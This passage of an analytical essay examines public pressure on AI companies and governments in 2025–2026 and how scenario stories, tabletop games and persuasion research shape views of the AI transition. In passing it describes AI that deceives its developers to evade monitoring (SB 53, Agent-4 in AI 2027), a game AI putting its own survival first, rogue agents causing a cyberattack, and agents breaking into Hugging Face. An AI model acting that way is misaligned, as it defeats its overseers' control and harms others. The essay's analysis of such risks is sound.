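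Job losses were only one of the protesters' concerns. At OpenAI in March, Platformer's reporter met people worried about surveillance, autonomous weapons, water, billionaires and human extinction. Most of them used AI regularly, and several were loyal Anthropic customers. The reporter wasn't sure that they formed a coalition. One of their chants, "Quit your job!", was aimed at OpenAI's employees, who could hurt the company more by leaving than three dozen people could by standing outside. A few opponents have been violent. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) contrasts an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a much broader and milder public unease.

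France's Yellow Vest movement shows how large a protest may have to be before a government pays to end it. Weinberg, in *U.S. AI-labor protests could eventually resemble the French Yellow-Vest protests*, collected the figures. The movement began over a fuel tax in 2018, and about 287,000 people took part on its biggest day. Within a month or so, the president had promised a €100 rise in the monthly minimum wage, and the concessions eventually came to about €17 billion. A day of protest on the same scale in the United States would involve about 1.4 million people:

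287,000 ÷ 69 million × 341 million ≈ 1.4 million

Even the march of 10,000 people in *AI 2027* would be less than a hundredth of that size, so it is believable that the march achieves nothing.

### Tucson's water and Project Blue

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres outside Tucson for a data centre called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, also wanted city water to cool the computers. To get it, Beale needed the city council to agree to make the site part of Tucson.

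Officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, so residents didn't know who would use the site. Arizona Luminaria, a local news organisation, found Amazon Web Services named in a 2023 county memo. Hundreds of people came to public meetings that summer, many of them angry about water and electricity in a desert city. On 6 August the council voted unanimously against bringing the site into Tucson.

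Beale redesigned the data centre to use air cooling, which needs far less water, and kept the site outside the city, where the council had no veto. In December the state utility commission approved an agreement to supply the data centre with power.

The residents had leverage because they could vote out the councillors, who controlled the water. They forced a costly redesign and protected the city's supply. But they couldn't stop the project, because the developer had found a substitute for the water and the county, which had controlled the land, had already agreed to sell it. By the end of 2025 the resource that mattered most was electricity, and state regulators made the decisions about it. In the earlier example of a governor and a data centre, a town's refusal hurt the AI company by a fixed amount. Tucson's experience suggests that the harm depends on how easily the company can do without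 what the town withholds.

Local opposition has had more success elsewhere. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Projects worth $46 billion were delayed rather than blocked, and some of the projects in the total may have had other problems too.

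In March 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the new electricity generation their data centres need, a fairly clear response to anger about household bills. Platformer pointed out that the pledge has no penalties and depends on states and local utilities to enforce it, so households have good reason to doubt that it will last.

### Contracts, strikes and staff letters

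Unions have won some of the most specific concessions on AI. Video-game performers in the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI copies of their voices and movements. The strike lasted almost eleven months, and members approved a new contract in July 2025. The contract requires companies to get a performer's consent to create a digital replica, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. Without the right to suspend consent, a studio could weaken a strike by using the replicas to keep working.

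Journalists at Politico already had an AI clause in their contract, which required notice of new tools and human oversight. News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026) reported that their union won an arbitration case that forced the company to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The tools had published error-filled reports that no editor had checked. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, wants a veto over any technology that affects patient care, which is not yet a general rule in hospitals.

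Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Most office workers who lose hours to AI have no contract to enforce and nobody to take their case to arbitration.

Staff at AI companies are scarcer and harder to replace. In February 2026, TechCrunch reported that more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their companies to support Anthropic, a competitor, in a dispute with the Pentagon.

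### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The dispute was over a contract that Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated with Pete Hegseth's Defense Department, and when the talks failed, OpenAI took over as the military's main AI supplier. On 5 March the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Hegseth gave military contractors six months to stop using the company's AI.

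Public pressure affected OpenAI. Customers posted that they were cancelling ChatGPT, and OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to ask for more safeguards because, in Platformer's account, an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees". If he was even partly right, OpenAI's leaders were thinking about their staff when they agreed the terms, though a rival's angry memo is weak evidence and Amodei soon apologised for its tone.

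In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has the President's support almost throughout, and the White House tightens its control over the company but never drives it out. The real dispute between President Trump and Anthropic was less orderly. Trump told Politico that he had fired the company "like dogs", and less than seven months later Amodei had lunch with him.

### Lunch at the White House

*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the guests at the lunch on 29 September 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on the President's right and Elon Musk on his left. The other guests included Amodei, Jeff Bezos, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft, the Vice President, the Treasury Secretary and the Speaker of the House. Everyone the reporters named was either a business leader or a national politician.

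The President and the companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of AI systems. In CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), the President compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Unlike a constitution, which normally establishes who may overrule whom, the accord is voluntary, and any company can ignore it.

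The public was anxious at the time. A week later, the Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* linked the accord to rising fears about safety. But some of the people involved in the accord had also voiced concern. Earlier in September, Amodei had asked the leading companies to slow down, and Musk had wanted safety measures to catch up. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg had played down the danger. The public record doesn't establish whether the accord was a response to voters or a compromise among executives. It did little for the President's standing. In early October, Navigator found that most Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI.

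### Trump and Xi

The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. After the first, in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) by Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control".

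The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Citizens of either country would find it hard to hold their leaders to the promise, or even to find out exactly what it was.

Public pressure is harder to trace here than in any of the other deals. Voters in both countries might welcome an agreement, but the leaders also had their own reasons to fear an accident or an attack. In *AI 2027*, Chinese overtures fail in August 2027, and the two countries sign a treaty only in July 2028, in the slowdown ending. The real talks started earlier than the scenario projected, but they have produced nothing as strong as that treaty.

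### How New York passed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, while technology companies lobbied for a weaker law. She signed it that December. The negotiations lowered the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

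*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) states that from January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Unlike the White House accord, the law is public, and the state can enforce it.

The companies' influence shows in the smaller fines. The public's influence is harder to measure, but the law exists despite the companies' lobbying and an order against state AI laws that the President signed in the same month. State politicians had already shown their strength in Washington in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill after governors and attorneys general from both parties objected.

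AI companies seem to think elections matter because voters and state legislators can hurt them. By March 2026, political committees that support the industry had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as groups in favour of regulation, according to Platformer.

### Checking *AI 2027*'s public

*AI 2027* made four forecasts that can be set against these figures.

| Forecast | Due | Latest comparable figure |
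|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Up to 500 in London, February 2026 |
| 4% name AI as the most important problem | 2027 | 1% name technology, September 2026 |
| 20% name AI as the most important problem | October 2027 | The same 1% |
| Net approval of the leading AI company is −35 | July 2027 | OpenAI at −24, spring 2025 |

The protest forecast looks too high. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and the largest march in the reports above was a twentieth of the forecast size and took place in another country. The authors expected people to gather in the capital, but many opponents went to local council and planning board meetings instead.

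The approval forecast isn't due until July 2027, and OpenAI's approval was already most of the way to the predicted level when the forecast was published. Whoever scores it should choose the poll question now, since questions about AI in general gave net figures from −43 to +1 in 2026. The 4% forecast could come true with a modest rise, but the 20% forecast would need something like the scenario's leak, and real scares in 2026 have not had that effect on Gallup's poll. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and the share of respondents naming technology was still only 1% in September.

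### Organised people and local governments

The household stories understate organised action. In *Manna* and *Lay-offs*, nobody negotiates a contract, and no town refuses a permit. Performers, journalists and residents did both in 2025 and 2026, often with some success. The stories are more accurate about workplaces without a union. Jane at Burger-G and Lara in her technology company probably have no contract that mentions AI, and neither do most real fast-food and technology workers.

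Insider scenarios understate local and state politics even more. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds enormous data centres without any dispute over land or water, and no state law hinders it. Leaving out state laws is easier to excuse, because the scenario came out in April 2025, before California and New York enacted theirs.

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, could change the plot. OpenBrain's staff work in San Francisco, and the law requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. The company might argue that the evidence was only circumstantial, or it might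 break the law. If it complied, state officials could know about Agent-4 before the *New York Times* did. The public might still have to wait for the leak, because the law keeps such reports confidential.

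## What people do when they play or read these stories

People who may one day have to make decisions about systems like Agent-4 have begun to practise in tabletop exercises, where they spend an afternoon playing a president or a chief executive. Experiments on reading test whether following one character instead of another changes what people believe or want.

### Who gets a seat at the table

Intelligence Rising, a long-running exercise about an AI race, began as a free-form role-play. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge describes the early games on its page *Intelligence Rising*. Players took the parts of "powerful actors" and could try anything, openly or in secret. Each turn covered two years, and an expert facilitator told the group what resulted. A game usually ended when somebody built an AI that could transform society. Later versions fixed the list of actors,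 their powers and the method for settling outcomes, so that less experienced facilitators could run them.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of overseeing 43 games in four years. The actors in these games are mainly states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet and Baidu. The paper's main lessons all concern relations between such actors: the danger of races, the need for international cooperation and the difficulty of reconciling corporate and national interests.

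The AI Futures Project's exercise starts in the middle of *AI 2027*, in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the organisation has run the four-hour exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a world war. The organisers don't mention strikes, elections or mass unemployment, though some games may have included them.

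The game starts in April 2027 because its designers felt that was the last point in their scenario that was close to a robust prediction. But players then start only months before superintelligence, when anything the public might have done in 2025 or 2026 is already settled.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one game. Adler sat opposite the players who had the roles of the President and the President's chief of staff, and next to a man who played the entire AI safety movement. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and learned that it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable.

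The organisers gave every player a character with influence over AI. This is sensible in a game for a dozen players, but it means the organisers decided who mattered before the game began. The result therefore can't be used as evidence that workers have no influence.

The public is sometimes a role in these games. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* advertised a session of the same game whose roles included "the press and public", played as a single actor. Their interests differ, since a reporter wants a story and a claims clerk whose hours were cut wants them back. A single player also can't show how hard it is for millions of people to agree on a demand. That player can call a national protest without persuading anyone to come, which makes the public too strong in one respect.

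RAND has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one of these simulations. In each two-hour run, players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it.

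Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so what players know can change their judgement even when their role stays the same. RAND wanted a wide range of participants because AI could affect so many areas of life. But a nurse who plays the Secretary of Defense has to represent the Defense Department's interests, so recruiting more varied players doesn't necessarily broaden the interests represented.

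*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that even governments depended on what the AI developer chose to share during a crisis, and that international negotiations were too slow. A European minister in such a crisis could be almost as dependent on the company for information as the public is in *AI 2027*.

### Why a group without a player cannot surprise the others

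In the Montréal session, the facilitator is called "Reality", plays everyone who has no player, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Dice can make the result unpredictable, but the possible outcomes are limited to those the facilitator has thought of.

Suppose the President's player announces a merger of the leading AI companies. No one plays a union, so the facilitator decides that there is a 10% chance of serious protest and rolls the dice. Even if the protest happens, it has no demands unless the facilitator invents some, and no player has spent the last hour planning it, so the President's player can just wait for the next turn.

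A game could include a player representing the electricians who maintain the data centres. In the first turn, she might learn that the companies plan to replace her members with robots. In the second, she secretly contacts electricians in three other states. In the third, they all walk out on the day of the merger and offer to return in exchange for two seats on the committee that controls the AI. The President offers higher pay, and she refuses. The other players now face a problem none of them had planned for, created by a player with private information, a plan that lasted several turns and a reason to turn down the first offer.

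A good facilitator could invent all this, but has little time to do so in a half-hour turn with a dozen players waiting for answers. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player of an AI Futures wargame wished the game could respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt it was limited by how little time the Game Master had to make decisions. Running the game more often doesn't solve the problem. If the same facilitator assumes in all 30 games that the public stays quiet, the results provide no evidence about whether real people would.

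Other organisers have shown that the roles are easy to change. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals Wargame*, which was adapted from the AI Futures exercise. Advocates, funders, the media, meat producers and makers of alternative proteins had roles alongside governments and AI companies. The organisers matched the roles to the players' expertise. Mass mobilisation struggled in the game, so having a role doesn't guarantee success. This was only one game, but we can learn more from that failure than from a game in which nobody could attempt a protest.

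None of these exercises can show that a role changes a person's judgement. When organisers cast someone with government experience as President, any difference between the President and the AI company could come from the role or from the person. Adler says in his title that the game changed how he thinks about AI risk, and Intelligence Rising has surveyed players before and after games. But players also spend hours listening to one another, which could change their minds whatever their role. A better test would assign roles at random and include a workers' representative in half the games.

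### How often outsiders help write scenarios

Computer scientists also use scenarios to explore new technology, and they involve outsiders fairly often. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library. They found 555 candidates, kept 59, and sorted those by how much influence participants had.

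| Level | What participants could do | Papers | Experts alone wrote | Both wrote | Non-experts alone wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank options or comment on them | 21 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Include | Change options the researchers had drafted | 13 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Collaborate | Help create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Own | Design the work with at least equal authority | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

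Language models wrote the scenarios in the two remaining "include" papers. In three further papers the researchers wrote and judged everything themselves.

Barnett and colleagues calculate that non-experts played a crucial role in 64% of the papers. They wrote the scenarios alone in 20%, wrote them with experts in 27%, and only evaluated what experts had written in 17%. People who only evaluate scenarios have much less influence than those who write them alone. For example, a claims clerk who rates five futures for an insurance office can say which she dislikes least, but she can't add a sixth in which the clerks decide how to use the AI. Participants had that kind of authority in only five papers (8%), one of which involved working-class people in Detroit.

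The counts don't measure how often workers take part. The review treats anyone with a professional background in a technology or its field as an expert, so a nurse who assesses hospital software might count as one. Only 21 of the papers were mainly about AI, and the others covered subjects such as virtual reality and privacy.

Most of the people who commented on drafts of *AI 2027* were experts. The acknowledgements list Gary Marcus, later a prominent critic, and Anton Korinek, an economist who later co-wrote the model with three futures for 2030. *AI 2027* also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A warehouse worker could have claimed the money, but only if she heard about the offer and found time to write.

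### What happens when readers follow a different character

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock used the term "transportation" for being absorbed in a story, with vivid images, strong feelings and little attention to anything else. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), they gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. In the first experiment, with 97 readers, those who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's and thought better of its sympathetic characters. In the second, with 69 readers, those who were more absorbed found fewer "false notes", or passages that didn't ring true.

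Telling readers that a story was fact or fiction generally made little difference to these effects. So an absorbed reader may come away from either *AI 2027* or *Manna* with new beliefs about the real world.

Much of this evidence is correlational, so it may be that readers who already fear psychiatric patients find such a story more absorbing. Green (2004), in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, found a related pattern among 152 students who read about a gay man at a college reunion. Readers who were more absorbed thought the story more realistic, and those with relevant knowledge or experience tended to be more absorbed. A congressional aide might therefore be drawn into the Oversight Committee's meetings and a fast-food worker into Jane's shift at Burger-G, and each might find the more familiar story more realistic.

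Hans Hoeken, Matthijs Kolthoff and José Sanders came closer to testing the effect of point of view itself in *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification and Narrative Persuasion* (2016). They wrote about characters with opposing aims, keeping the events the same but varying whose perspective the reader followed. Readers identified more with the character whose perspective they shared, and their attitudes moved towards that character's.

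These experiments can't be applied directly to AI scenarios because they involve two people in one dispute, who know roughly what they are arguing about. In the AI scenarios, the claims clerk and the director who voted to release the agent never meet, and each knows things the other doesn't.

### A named person and a vivid detail

A household story may also benefit from the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to one particular person than to many anonymous people. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid people $5 for completing a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

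If this result carried over to AI, a story about one clerk would arouse more concern than a figure of 1.5 million missing jobs, and adding the figure to the story might even weaken it. But later evidence is much less impressive. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's responses that it accounts for:

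0.05² = 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent

Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the 2007 studies with 1,004 people and found no effect. Their participants made imaginary donations, while the original participants gave real money, so the result isn't conclusive. Still, a novelist can't count on a named victim to move readers more than a good statistic would.

The evidence that detail can distort judgements of probability is better. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average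 estimates (geometric means) were:

- suspension of relations: 0.14%
- invasion of Poland and suspension of relations: 0.47%

An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, since every future that contains both also contains the suspension. But the analysts who read about the invasion gave an estimate more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

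A scenario forecast works in a similar way. A reader who doubts that the US government would ever take over rival companies' data centres may find it more likely after reading about the stolen model, the frightened President and the deal with the chief executives. Some of that change may be justified, because the reader may not have considered that route to a takeover before, but the experiment gives reason to doubt the rest. It also suggests that experience doesn't protect officials from this effect, since its participants were professional forecasters.

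The boiler that the clerk's family can't afford is a vivid detail too. It makes their trouble easier to imagine, but it doesn't make the insurer more likely to cut her hours.

### Stories about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the reader the main character, rather than a named victim. They built a system of AI agents that helps people write about their own lives under a different policy future. They tested it in two preregistered experiments, one on science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite cybersecurity with 894. Some participants wrote a personal story with the system, others read a short expert text on the same topic, and a third group used the system to write about something unrelated.

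The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers normally vary.

| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the expert text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

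If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 means the average story-writer felt closer to the risk than about 65% of the people who read the expert's text. This held even for participants who disliked AI.

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but their effect on policy attitudes was more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding. Perhaps most people already had opinions about science funding and had never thought about satellites. Making a problem feel close doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. A household story about displacement could make readers worry about their own jobs without changing their views on a basic income.

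The experiments didn't isolate the effect of point of view. Participants who wrote a personal story, unlike those who read the expert's text, were the main character, helped write the text, and worked with an AI. Neither topic was the AI transition.

### A vice president, a falling market and an export order

Events outside experiments suggest that the scenarios reached powerful readers. JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, share prices fell in the week of Citrini's memo, and there was a dispute over *Europe 2031*.

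Vance read the scenario, but that doesn't show it influenced him. To show that, someone would have to know what he thought beforehand and what he would otherwise have decided. Politicians who already worry about China and AI are also more likely to read a scenario about those subjects. Even if it did change his mind, it may have made him more eager to beat China, which is the effect Marcus feared.

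The case for Citrini's influence on the market is a little stronger, because investors trade quickly and leave a record. But many things move share prices in any week. An economist would first estimate how far the shares would have fallen anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole market fell by 1% and that software shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market. If they actually fell by 4%, the unexplained part would be:

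4% − (1.5 × 1%) = 2.5%

Citrini's memo could account for that 2.5%, but so could a software company's poor results on the same day. Comparing the companies the memo named with similar ones it didn't name would help. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that investors believed the story, since some might have sold only because they expected other readers to sell.

*Europe 2031* shows why readers should be careful about inferring influence from timing. Two days after it was published, an American export order restricted Anthropic's latest model, much like an event in the plot. A European think piece could not plausibly have caused that order so quickly. But if a European government had announced a new AI policy that week, commentators might well have credited the scenario. Legislators who debate a scenario show that they found it worth discussing. Evidence of influence would be a draft law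 that changed afterwards, with a record of who asked for the change and why.

The best-documented influence of these stories is on other scenario writers. Daan Juijn reviewed *AI 2027* before it was published and later co-wrote *Europe 2031* in the same format. A point of view can spread this way, as new authors learn from earlier ones what a serious scenario looks like.

### Do the stories narrow the options?

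*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that influential accounts of AI treat its course as already determined and so limit the policies people will consider. It compares three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could kill everyone and wants strict international control. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to bring abundance and sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on present harms to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer more practical regulation, with more democratic control.

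Their concern applies fairly well to *AI 2027*. The story has two endings, and a vote by ten people determines which one happens. A reader who wanted to prevent the disaster might think about who should sit on that committee without asking why there has to be a committee.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's evidence comes from the three texts, so it can't establish that any official considered fewer options after reading them. None of the texts is a scenario or a story, and not all of them treat the future as fixed. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, MIRI wants the world to have an "off switch", and DAIR holds that communities can refuse harmful technology even when it would work.

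*AI 2027* presents some narrowing as useful. AI Futures Project argues that testing a policy proposal in a story can expose its weak points and so lead to a better proposal. On this view, a policy that fails in a story would probably also fail in practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that writing out a whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed.

That defence depends on what the writer knows. If someone proposes that data centres should need the consent of nearby towns, a writer who has never attended a planning meeting might test the idea with a story in which the towns quickly give in, then reject it as unrealistic. After Tucson's dispute over water for Project Blue, a local councillor could find the proposal's real weakness by writing a more plausible story, in which the developer redesigns the building and finds another supplier.

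### One set of events, two vantage points

None of these experiments tests whether readers draw different conclusions about the same AI transition when it is told from a lab's point of view or a household's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes fairly close. It randomly assigned AI experts to one of four readings, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario and a neutral magazine article about AI misuse. But the readings had different authors, subjects and arguments, so a difference between the groups couldn't be attributed to point of view.

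A better experiment could use the opening example of the board and the claims clerk. Each reader would get one of four versions at random, all describing the same events.

| | Only what the character could know | The same story, with a page of facts from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a director | The vote, the rival and the company's cash | Adds the clerk's hours, the trainee scheme and the boiler |
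| Follows the clerk | Her hours, the trainee scheme and the boiler | Adds the vote, the rival and the company's cash |

The second column gives all readers the full set of facts, because changing the character normally changes which facts readers learn. If the directors' readers and the clerk's readers disagree in the first column but agree in the second, missing information caused the disagreement, and a fact sheet could resolve it. If they disagree in both, sympathy or attention is the more likely cause.

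The experimenter would ask readers, before and after they read, how likely such layoffs are, who is to blame, who should decide when a company may release an AI, and what the government should do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used this before-and-after method. It also gave one group articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check whether a single reading session could produce a measurable change. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted. This is in doubt because Green and Appel (2024) describe readers as changed "at least temporarily".

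The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

readers per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

The experiment would need 55 readers per group to detect an effect of 0.54, the larger of Ashkinaze and colleagues' effects on attitudes compared with an expert text, and 625 per group to detect the smaller one, 0.16. Testing whether the fact sheet removes an effect of 0.16 takes about twice as many per group, or 5,000 readers across the four versions. The experimenter should also use several pairs of stories by different writers, in case one writer is better at kitchen scenes than boardroom scenes.

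A clear result would show that vantage point changes people's judgement, but not whether it makes that judgement better or worse. The experimenter could test this by also asking readers to forecast something that will soon be known, such as how many software developers aged 22 to 25 will have jobs in a year. The most accurate forecasts might come from readers who followed the director, who knew when the agent would be released, or from readers who followed the clerk, who knew that her office had stopped hiring.
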